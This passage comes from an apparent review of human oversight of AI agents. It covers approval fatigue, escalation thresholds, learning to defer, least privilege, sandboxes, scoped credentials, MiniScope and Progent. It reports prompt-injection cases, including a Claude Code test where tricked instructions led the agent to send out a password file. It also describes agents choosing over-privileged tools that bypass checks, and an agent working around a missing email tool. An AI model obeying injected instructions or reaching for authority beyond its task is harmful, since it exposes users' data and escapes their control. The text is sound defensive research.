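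The same theory gives a rough estimate of how much the rarity of harmful actions could explain for agents. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers of Hossain and colleagues stopped 45% of harmful requests and wrongly refused 8.3% of legitimate ones. If people with the same ability to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones were as reluctant to refuse as Claude Code's users, who turn down 3% of prompts, they would stop about 27% of harmful requests. On this estimate, rarity accounts for a little over half of the gap between 45% and 13.6%. The calculation mixes different people and different kinds of action, so the true share could easily be much smaller or larger. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

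The most likely explanation for the rest is what the person was trying to do. Hossain's and Yan's participants only had to judge requests, while Anthropic's testers were interrupted by prompts during a coding session. Li and colleagues describe a failure they call task-focused tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on finishing that they have no attention left for signs of risk. Only 24% of their participants noticed the warning at the start. If this is the main difference, a dedicated reviewer would catch more harmful actions than an employee who approves requests between other jobs.

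Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average. A majority vote of seven students did worse than a typical individual, because a vote corrects mistakes only if most voters are right.

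If three people reviewed an agent's commands and each had an independent 13.6% chance of stopping a dangerous one, a majority vote would stop only 5% of dangerous commands. Giving each person a veto would stop about 35%, but it would take three times as much review time as a single reviewer and lead to more wrong refusals.

Feedback is more promising. In a second experiment, on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues mixed ordinary images with others for which people learned whether they had answered correctly. Raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50% reduced misses, even though the share among the ordinary images stayed at 20%. This supports planting harmful requests among an agent's real ones, provided the reviewer learns each time whether she was right. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve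 detection beyond having two people screen each case.

### The missing experiment on wider permissions

None of these studies varied how much the agent was permitted to do. Yan kept the 18 actions the same and changed how people made the permission decisions. Hossain and colleagues changed the amount and arrangement of information in the prompt. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people doing eight tasks alone with the same people doing eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses websites. No published experiment appears to have changed only the agent's tools or permissions while keeping the task and the harmful request the same.

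The claim that reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful actions as permissions widen is an inference from separate findings. If every call needs approval, more tools usually mean more prompts, and testers who had answered more prompts caught less. Additional routine requests also make harmful ones rarer, and people doing visual search tasks miss more targets when targets are rare. General-purpose tools produce requests that are harder to judge, and the programmers in Dissanayake's study missed far more defects in some tasks than in others. The evidence for each step comes from different people doing different work, and nobody has measured the combined effect.

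In Hossain's study, a longer history made almost no difference to volunteers who had the full log, which doesn't fit the expected pattern. They approved 20 of the 60 harmful requests from workflows with 12 steps and 19 of the 60 from shorter workflows. The numbers are small, and an agent can take many steps with only a few tools, so this is weak evidence about the effect of wider permissions.

Interviews leave the same gap, and Dhanorkar and colleagues call for studies of oversight on longer and more complex tasks.

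Anthropic's method could be adapted to test directly how an agent's permissions affect detection. Researchers would randomly assign testers to an agent with a few narrow tools or one with a shell, and give both groups the same task. If the same dangerous request appeared after the same number of prompts, any difference in detection would come from the kind of requests around it. If it appeared at the same point in the task, the difference would also include the effect of any extra prompts. With about 300 testers in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 14% to 7%, so a trial as large as Anthropic's could compare three sets of permissions.

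## When asking more often makes an agent less safe

An employer worried about an agent may require approval for more of its actions. Each extra request gives the reviewer another chance to stop a harmful action, but it may also make her less attentive to later requests. If her attention drops far enough, asking more often lets more harm through.

Escalation means sending an action to a person instead of letting it run automatically. A reviewer stops a share q × d of all harmful actions, where q is the share that reach her and d is the share of those she catches. Escalating more actions raises q, so the share she stops falls only if d shrinks by a larger factor than q grows. If q doubles, for example, d has to fall by more than half.

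### Three premises and their weak points

The claim that less escalation can be safer has three premises:

- A reviewer's attention is limited.
- Each request uses up some of it.
- A filter, meaning a rule or a model that decides which actions go to a person, can rank actions by risk better than chance.

One person can review only so much attentively in one sitting, but an employer can hire a second reviewer or give the first one a break. Breaks restored some attention in Vance's experiments. However, this approach means paying for more reviewers as the agent takes more actions.

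There is good evidence that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, but it doesn't show that every request reduces attention equally. Checking a file listing probably tires a reviewer less than checking a long database command. Some requests may even make her more attentive, as when the programmers in Dissanayake's study caught more defects after learning that they had missed some.

The most serious objections concern the filter. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent without email access that sends a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. A filter that treats calendar edits as low-risk would let this through. Anthropic acknowledges that whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances the model can't see. In *NIST RFI Response*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, Mallah (2026) warns that an agent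 could also gather data and passwords through individually permitted steps. A filter that scores one step at a time could rate them all as safe.

### A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the argument into a simple model. After l reviews, a reviewer's reliability is

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

A reviewer's reliability is the chance that she stops a harmful action when it reaches her. She makes no mistakes in her first C reviews, where C is her capacity. Each further review lowers her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

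Suppose a reviewer's capacity is 25 actions a day and the agent takes 100. If she reviews them all, her reliability is 100% for the first 25, averages 59% over the next 40 and stays at 20% for the last 35. Her average for the day is about 56%, so she misses about 44% of the harm if it is spread evenly across the actions.

If a filter sends her only 40 actions, including 90% of the harmful ones, her reliability is still 70% at the fortieth review and averages 94%. She then stops 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%, of all harmful actions, and the other 15% get through. About ten of those 15 percentage points are harmful actions the filter didn't send her, and the other five are ones she reviewed but failed to stop. Sending her 60 actions would be worse, because her average reliability would fall to 79% and she would miss 21% of the harmful actions even if the filter sent her all of them.

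A poor filter makes selective review worse than full review. If the filter picks 40 actions at random, they contain only 40% of the harm, and she misses 62% of the total, compared with 44% when she reviews everything. For selective review to do better, the 40 actions have to contain more than about 59% of the harm.

The balance shifts as wider permissions lead the agent to take more actions:

| Actions per day | Harm missed if she reviews everything | Share of harm in 40 actions picked at random | Share of harm the filter's 40 actions must contain to do better |
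|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 80% | 93% |
| 100 | 44% | 40% | 59% |
| 200 | 62% | 20% | 40% |

With 25 actions or fewer, the reviewer can check them all and miss nothing. With 50, a filter has to find nearly all the harm to be worth using. With 200, a filter that finds half the harm is better than full review, although it must still do better than chance to find that much in a fifth of the actions.

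The order of the requests also matters, because an extra review does damage only if it comes before a harmful request. If the reviewer checked the filter's 40 actions before the other 60, she would stop about 88% of the harm, slightly more than by reviewing the 40 alone. A reviewer can sort finished work this way, but approval prompts are harder to sort because they arrive when the agent needs an answer.

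The model uses an optimistic detection rate for fresh reviewers. If a reviewer's rate instead fell from 17% to 5% after her fiftieth request, close to the rates in Anthropic's trial, she would stop 11% of the harm by reviewing all 100 actions and about 15% by reviewing only the 40 the filter selects. Fewer requests would still be better, but most of the harm would get through either way.

### Turan's simulation

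Turan also applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. He chose many hard cases, such as disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk, and a language model scored the rest from 0 to 100. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, so moving the threshold changed the escalation rate.

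| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

"Danger let through" is the share of the 83 actions labelled as needing approval or blocking that neither the filter nor the reviewer stopped. The filter lets most of it through when few actions are escalated, and the tired reviewer does when all of them are.

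Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the result is not evidence about how real reviewers behave. A best escalation rate below 100% is unsurprising in a model that includes a reviewer who tires and a filter that works reasonably well. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study that would fit the curve to real people.

The 64% escalation rate is also a poor target for employers. Two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so even a perfect filter would have escalated most of them. The best rate could be far lower where only one action in several thousand is harmful. The filter also performed poorly on these hard cases, catching every dangerous action only when it escalated almost every safe one too.

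People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had three language models label the same 125 actions while playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which is usually described as moderate. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Some of this disagreement came from the different attitudes to risk that Turan assigned, so human reviewers might agree more or less.

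### When people switch the prompts off

Frequent requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether, without any gradual loss of attention first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, often through a setting known as "YOLO mode". These users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

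These real incidents are better evidence than a simulation for the claim that too many prompts can leave an agent with no reviewer. But they include only cases where something went wrong. They don't show how many people switch prompts off without trouble, or how many would leave them on if there were fewer.

### How unequal costs set the threshold

The level of risk at which an agent should ask depends on how serious the two possible mistakes are. Turan's scoring gives a penalty of 1 for interrupting a person over a safe action and 50 for automatically running an action that should have been blocked. Suppose an action has probability p of being harmful, and asking carries a penalty of 1 whatever the answer. With a perfect reviewer, asking prevents an expected penalty of 50 × p, so it is worthwhile if p is above 2%. If the penalty for running the harmful action were only 5, asking would be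 worthwhile only if p were above 20%.

Turan found that escalating almost everything was the lowest-cost policy when the reviewer never tires and the costs are set at a ratio of 50 to 1. He chose that ratio himself and notes that a less extreme one would change the result.

The threshold for asking rises when the reviewer misses some harmful actions. If her detection rate is d, asking prevents an expected loss of only 50 × p × d, so p has to exceed 1 / (50 × d). At a detection rate of 50%, the threshold is 4%. At the 13.6% average in Anthropic's trial, it is about 15%. An action with a 10% chance of doing serious harm would then fall below the threshold, even though it is unsafe to run. The employer needs another protection against it, such as a permission rule that forbids it.

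Each request may also tire the reviewer and weaken the reviews that follow. Suppose a reviewer in Turan's model has just passed her capacity and has 20 more requests to come, each with a 5% chance of being harmful, so that on average one will be. An extra request lowers her reliability on each of the 20 by two percentage points, which adds 0.02 × 50 = 1 to the expected loss. The extra request therefore costs 2 instead of 1, and the threshold for making it doubles to about 4%.

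Requiring approval for file searches may seem to add almost no work if each takes a second to approve, but the reviewer may then pay less attention to outgoing mail. An employer who considers each type of action separately will overlook this effect.

### Research on when a classifier should defer to a person

These ideas, which Turan doesn't present as new, come from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as scans that do or don't show a tumour. Since Chow's work in the 1950s, researchers have studied classifiers that decline to answer when unsure and pass the case to a person. This approach ignores how good the person is. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the system also estimates how likely the person is to be right. In its basic form, the system hands over a case when the person is at least as likely as the classifier to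 get it right.

That rule can give an excellent expert far more cases than she has time for. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore limited each expert's workload. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to err on each case, then assigns the cases to minimize expected cost within those limits. It can count some errors more heavily than others, since missing a fraud may be much worse than delaying an honest payment. In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. DeCCaF keeps the workload limits fixed and treats an analyst as equally accurate on her first and last cases.

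*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its simulated experts improve during a short warm-up and then decline along an S-shaped curve. They tire only from the cases they handle, so each handover affects how useful the next one will be. The paper's system, FALCON, learns by trial and error when to save the expert for later.

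Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its average accuracy across different divisions of work between the classifier and the expert. On a standard set of images, with fatigue patterns the systems hadn't trained on, FALCON scored 76.2 under normal fatigue and the best alternative scored 71.6. When the expert stayed accurate throughout, the scores were 79.7 and 77.3, and dividing the work had no clear advantage over giving it all to the classifier or the expert. Accounting for fatigue therefore helped more when the expert tired more. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also used a decline reported for radiologists, whose detection rate on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but the experts in that test were simulated too.

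People's accuracy may not decline smoothly as they tire. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that a radiologist might tire during the morning and recover after lunch. Among people who had labelled images for an earlier study, they found nine who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. This shows that such a decline can happen, but not how common it is, because the nine were selected for their decline. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the expert's recent right and wrong answers instead of assuming a fatigue curve.

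This would be hard to copy for an office assistant, because a wrong approval may not be discovered for months. Planted harmful requests could provide a record of wrong approvals, if enough were planted to show a change. The deferral studies also use separate cases with agreed answers, whereas an agent's actions build on one another and people may disagree about the risk.

### Proposals to ask only about actions that matter

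In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 substantive replies and found a recurring proposal that human oversight should increase with an agent's autonomy and the stakes. Docusign, which sells contract-signing software, gave the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint.

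In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent, warns of approval fatigue. It suggests that users set their own risk tolerance and that the agent ask only when an action's estimated risk exceeds it. The agent would periodically summarize its other actions for the user. This approach depends on estimating risk well. In its discussion of attack detectors, Perplexity acknowledges that when attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector makes few errors.

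In its submission, Anthropic also warns of approval fatigue and argues that approving every action removes much of the benefit of having an agent. It wants oversight to shift towards reviewing plans, questions from the agent when it is uncertain, and warnings before actions that are hard to undo. On the most complex tasks, its model Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. This suggests that Claude asks more when it has more reason to. Anthropic concedes that the result doesn't show whether Claude asks at the right moments, and an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask at all.

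These companies sell agents, and customers prefer agents that interrupt them less. But people who don't sell agents also support selective approval. Mallah recommends human authorisation for actions that are irreversible or affect the outside world, which also leaves many actions without a prompt. He would rely first on fixed controls outside the model rather than on a supervising model, since an agent that can deceive people might deceive that model too.

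In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) similarly suggest automatically approving low-risk actions, such as reading a file already in the project folder, and asking about commands that modify system files. They found that approval during a run, which 15 of the 21 systems they surveyed use, places the heaviest mental burden on users. Deliberately overloading a reviewer is also a recognised security risk, and fewer routine prompts would make it harder to do.

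### The case for asking about everything

Requiring approval for every action makes sense when an agent takes few actions. Reviewing ten emails a day is unlikely to exhaust anyone's attention, and a filter that selected which emails to review would save only a few minutes while adding a new way to miss harm. The argument for selective approval becomes stronger as the agent is permitted to do more and takes more actions.

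A person who sees every action may also notice harm that no one designed the filter to catch. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails and those from one particular person, meaning only the emails that person sent during the month. The agent prepares to delete both groups. A filter that automatically approves deletions the user has requested would allow this, but the user might notice the mistake from the number of messages shown in an approval prompt. Anthropic wants to keep approval of individual actions as a backstop where it is still useful.

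Seeing every action might also help a reviewer connect steps that look harmless separately, but she would have to remember the earlier steps and relate them to the current one. Hossain's volunteers approved more than half of the harmful requests when they had only a conventional prompt. A record of the agent's earlier steps would probably help the reviewer more than having approved each one.

Under the computer security principle of complete mediation, a system should check every attempt to use a protected resource. Software can do this by comparing each action with a fixed list of what the agent may do, without asking a person every time. An employer can then reserve the reviewer's attention for the actions that need judgment.

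The choice between full and selective approval depends on how much harm the filter misses. To find out, an employer has to look at some of the automatically approved actions, which she can do by inspecting a random sample afterwards. If harm is rare, the sample has to be large. When one automatically approved action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a harmful one.

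## Least privilege: granting only what the task needs

An employer can also reduce the work of oversight by limiting what an assistant can do. If an office assistant cannot send mail outside the company, nobody has to check whether an outsider should see an attachment.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It was one of a set of design principles that, *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts, grew out of Saltzer's work on Multics, an early multi-user system. The full paragraph on least privilege, reprinted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), gives two main reasons for it. Fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error,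 and they reduce the ways in which privileged programs can interact, so fewer unwanted combinations are possible.

Two of their other principles affect how well least privilege works in practice. Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it, so a forgotten rule blocks some work instead of exposing a file. Psychological acceptability means protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

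Removing a permission lowers several parts of the cost of oversight. If an agent can't take an action, nobody has to approve it, the agent doesn't have to wait for an answer, and the action can't do harm. Limiting the agent's environment can have a similar effect without removing any tool. For example, if an agent can delete files only in a spare copy of a folder, the employer can let it do so without asking for approval. Either way, somebody has to work out what the task needs, so setting up permissions takes more work.

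### Agents use authority they don't need

Spare permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built ToolPrivBench to test whether agents use privileges they don't need. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three of the tools are standard and three carry more privilege. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database and bypass those checks.

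Yang and colleagues gave agents five turns in scenarios where the first call to each of three standard tools fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. They counted how often an agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

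Agents used powerful tools more often when other tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying one standard tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the test in October and isolated the effect of failures. When no tool failed, two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. When tools failed temporarily, the models turned to a powerful tool too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios.

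Yang's measure also leaves out agents that try each standard tool once and then use a powerful one. In the simulation, a second call to any standard tool would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use of a powerful tool, the rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3% for Kimi K2.5 and from 5.7% to 16.0% for GPT-5.2.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from using powerful tools early. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. It cut their scores on a test of harmful behaviour by more than 80%, but the rate of early use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training specifically for least privilege worked better, lowering the rate to 27% in Qwen3-8B.

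Telling the agent about privilege helps too. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool giving its access type and a privilege score from 1 to 10. The labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's early use of powerful tools, from 38.4% to 19.1%, but mostly because the model tried all the standard tools before turning to a powerful one. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry failed tools raised the share of tasks it completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, which an employer can prevent by removing those tools.

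The benchmark shows that agents use authority they don't need, but it doesn't measure how much damage follows. Its scenarios are simulations, and using a powerful tool is not in itself harmful. The models tested are also out of date. Parkinson and colleagues used a newer one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to draft the privilege labels, but they didn't test which tools it would choose, and no published run of the benchmark appears to cover current models.

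### Credentials that cover less

To act on someone's behalf, an agent needs a credential, such as a password or an access token. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan writes that companies typically give an agent every credential its role might require and leave them all in place for every task. Noyan argues for supplying only the credentials each task needs, because an agent can't misuse one it doesn't have.

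The usual way to limit a credential is OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with Google" buttons. The user signs in on the service's own page, so the agent never receives the password. The service then issues a token with one or more scopes, each covering a set of operations, such as reading calendar events.

Products often request more permissions than they need. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compared the permissions that connectors in ChatGPT and Claude requested with the actions those connectors offered. Six of the nine connectors they checked requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail.

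Even a well-chosen scope can be too broad for the task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, not the particular one the user wants. A token for sending mail permits both a reply to a colleague and a message that sends the salary file to a stranger, and the mail service has no way to check which one the user asked for.

A program outside the agent's control can check the agent's requests before authorizing them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup in the web version of Claude Code. The agent holds only a limited credential for saving code to GitHub. A separate program checks that the agent is saving to the permitted branch (a separate line of work within the project) and only then attaches the real token.

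Some servers don't check credentials at all. Errico and colleagues note that MCP gained support for OAuth only in March 2025 and that sign-in remains optional. They cite the security company Knostic, which counted more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without sign-in.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a program can reach, whatever commands it runs. Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic released in 2025, lets the agent read and change files in the project folder, blocks changes elsewhere and allows network connections only to approved addresses. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts. The agent asks the user for permission only when it tries to go outside these limits.

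The file and network limits depend on each other. If an agent can reach any address, it can send out private files it can read. If it can change any file, it may be able to alter the settings that confine it.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own internal use. That would cut an employee's 200 daily prompts to 32. With the invented figures used earlier, in which a review costs 50 cents and one action in 10,000 is harmful, the employer saves $84 a day in review time. Whether losses from missed harm also fall depends on how much the sandbox limits the damage. Suppose that without a sandbox, a harmful action does $20,000 of damage and the reviewer stops half of such actions. The 168 actions that no longer need approval would then have carried an expected loss of $168 a day under review. If the sandbox limits the damage to $1,000 per harmful action, the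 expected loss falls to about $17, even though nobody reviews them. Approving the same actions automatically without a sandbox would raise the expected loss to $336.

The 84% measures prompts, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test that gives some idea of what a boundary can add. In February 2026, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code ordinary-looking instructions that included reading a file of cloud passwords and sending it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a model checking for departures from the user's wishes had little to flag. Blocking access to the password file or the outside address would still have stopped the theft.

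### Calculating the smallest set of permissions

Choosing scopes by hand is tedious when a service has dozens of them. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to do it automatically:

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope looks up which scopes would permit each call and calculates the smallest sufficient set, counting any scopes the user has already granted.
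3. If the plan needs a new scope, the user can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it.
4. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes before passing it to the service with the user's real credentials.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call can grant more scopes than a plan needs. Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope X covers 4 operations and permits only the first call, while scope Y covers 6 and permits both. Choosing call by call would grant both X and Y, although Y alone is enough. Google Calendar has 37 operations, and 24 of them can be permitted in more than one way. MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an optimisation problem, weighting each scope by the number of operations it covers and finding the selection with the lowest total weight that permits every call in the plan.

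Zhu and colleagues tested it on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, leading commercial models of 2025 found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often MiniScope would ask for confirmation. It asked on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. When a security-conscious language model played the user, MiniScope asked for a quarter as many confirmations as a system that granted each operation separately. They didn't test MiniScope with real people or measure how many attacks it would stop.

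MiniScope's protection also depends on the user noticing an excessive request. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains hidden instructions to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user to grant full access to Gmail. A careful user refuses, but this is another approval prompt, and someone who approves it may grant far more than one action. MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within the granted scopes, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

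### Limits on how the agent uses a tool

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check the details of each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules about both the tool and the values the agent gives it, such as a rule that allows messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, in keeping with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

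People can write such rules themselves, but Progent also has a language model write them for each task. Suppose Alice asks an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in her email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes sending her a Slack message that summarizes her recent mail, so the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up Alice's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to messages addressed to her. If one of the emails contains instructions to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but no rule allows it to send email.

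An attacker might also trick the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. If the new set allows nothing the old one didn't, it takes effect automatically. Any expansion needs approval. The user can decide each time or leave the decision to a fixed setting.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% in the first collection, AgentDojo, and from 70.3% to 3.9% in the second, ASB. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

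A cruder defence, which removed whole tools that a task didn't seem to need, stopped fewer attacks than Progent and prevented more legitimate work. Without a mail tool, an agent can't answer Alice, but with an unrestricted one it can write to anyone.

Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo expanded what the agent could do. This suggests that people would have little to review, although the figure is a share of rule changes rather than of tasks or actions. GPT-4o is also an old model that was easy to attack, and newer models may have less to gain from Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only what the task requires, such as one that persuades an agent to book a particular hotel from a list of suitable ones.

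| Mechanism | Safety | Task success | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials | Six of nine connectors held more access than they needed; effect on harm not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Claude Code's sandbox | No rate reported | Not reported | 84% fewer in internal use |
| MiniScope | Finds the smallest set of scopes; no attacks tested | Not measured; adds 1–6% to running time | A quarter as many as separate approval of each operation, for one simulated user |
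| Progent | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% | About the same | 6% of rule changes needed approval |

### What narrow permissions cost

Least privilege requires someone to know what a task needs before the agent does it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, when predicting the permissions for a task, left out some that the work required and granted sensitive ones that it never used. Making the models more cautious would reduce the unnecessary grants but leave out more of the necessary permissions.

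A task may have no single smallest set of sufficient permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) is about pairs of sufficient permission sets that nobody can rank because neither contains the other. For example, an agent that needs a client's phone number could get it by reading everything in that client's folder or by reading only the names and numbers of all clients. Which option is safer depends on what the company most wants to protect.

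An agent leaves work undone when it has too little access or won't use the access it has. In Parkinson's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to use powerful tools early, doing so in 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, met three temporary errors, then stopped and reported the failure. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% of the tasks and used a powerful tool in 87.7% of scenarios. An employer who chose Claude would have a safer agent, but somebody would have to restart many unfinished tasks. The instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry raised Claude's completion rate to 32.0%, so some tasks had gone unfinished because it gave up too early, not because the tools were too narrow.

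Another option, which the Model Context Protocol recommends, is to start with few permissions and add more as the task requires them. Nobody then has to predict what the task will need, but requests for more permissions interrupt the work and bring back waiting, review time and approval fatigue.

The user may also stop the requests by granting permanent access. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a user who gets tired of prompts while working in a sales folder and chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool. The permission remains after the job is done, and it also lets the tool search her home folder. If the permission covers a whole file-management tool, the same click lets the tool delete files as well as list them.

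Permissions granted this way accumulate. MiniScope discards a session's grants when the session ends, but it keeps those marked "always", and its calculation does not count them again. A simulated user who always chose that option had to confirm only the first few requests, after which the agent held every permission it had ever needed. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes between authorising each action correctly and maintaining least privilege over time. An agent may have had permission for every action and still hold access from jobs it finished months ago. Someone has to revoke that access, which is another recurring part of the work of setting up permissions.

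*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge least-privilege systems by the attacks they prevent and also by their wrongful refusals, the burden they place on users and the delays they cause.

### When a grant is too narrow or too wide

An example with invented figures shows how the costs trade off. An assistant takes 200 actions a day on a company's shared drive, and one in 10,000 is harmful, so a harmful action happens on about 2% of days. Nobody reviews actions that the assistant's permissions already allow. Each request for more access takes an employee two minutes, including finding out why the assistant stopped, and costs $2.

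| What the assistant can open | Requests for more access per day | Cost of handling them | Damage from one harmful action | Expected harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One file at a time | 40 | $80 | $500 | $10 | $90 |
| The project's folder | 4 | $8 | $2,000 | $40 | $48 |
| The whole drive | 0 | $0 | $10,000 | $200 | $200 |

Narrowing the agent's access from the whole drive to one folder adds $8 in request costs and avoids $160 of expected harm. Narrowing it again, to single files, adds another $72 in request costs and avoids only another $30 of expected harm. Granting access to the folder is cheapest because the folder matches how the work is divided, so the agent seldom needs anything outside it and most of the company's files stay out of reach.

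How wide the grant should be depends on how much damage a harmful action could do. If the drive held only published brochures and a harmful action did $200 of damage, opening the whole drive would cost $4 a day, less than the $8 spent on requests under the folder grant. If it held medical records, even 40 requests a day might be worth their cost.

People are most likely to abandon the strictest grant. If the employee gets tired of 40 requests a day and clicks "always allow" for the whole drive, the cost rises from $90 to $200, and her employer may still believe that the assistant opens one file at a time. Psychological acceptability matters because a slightly wider grant that people keep can be safer than a narrow one that they bypass.

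No published study appears to have measured how the total cost of the same work changes with the breadth of an agent's permissions. Separate findings on unneeded permissions, failed tasks and repeated prompts imply that very broad and very narrow permissions can both be expensive, but the breadth that would cost a real company the least is unknown.

### A coding agent that needs a shell

Suppose an agent has to fix a web shop whose automated tests are failing. It needs to run the tests, install the packages they depend on and edit several files. It can't do this with a few narrow tools, because the commands it will need depend on what it finds. Anthropic considers coding agents of limited use without access to a user's files, shell and network.

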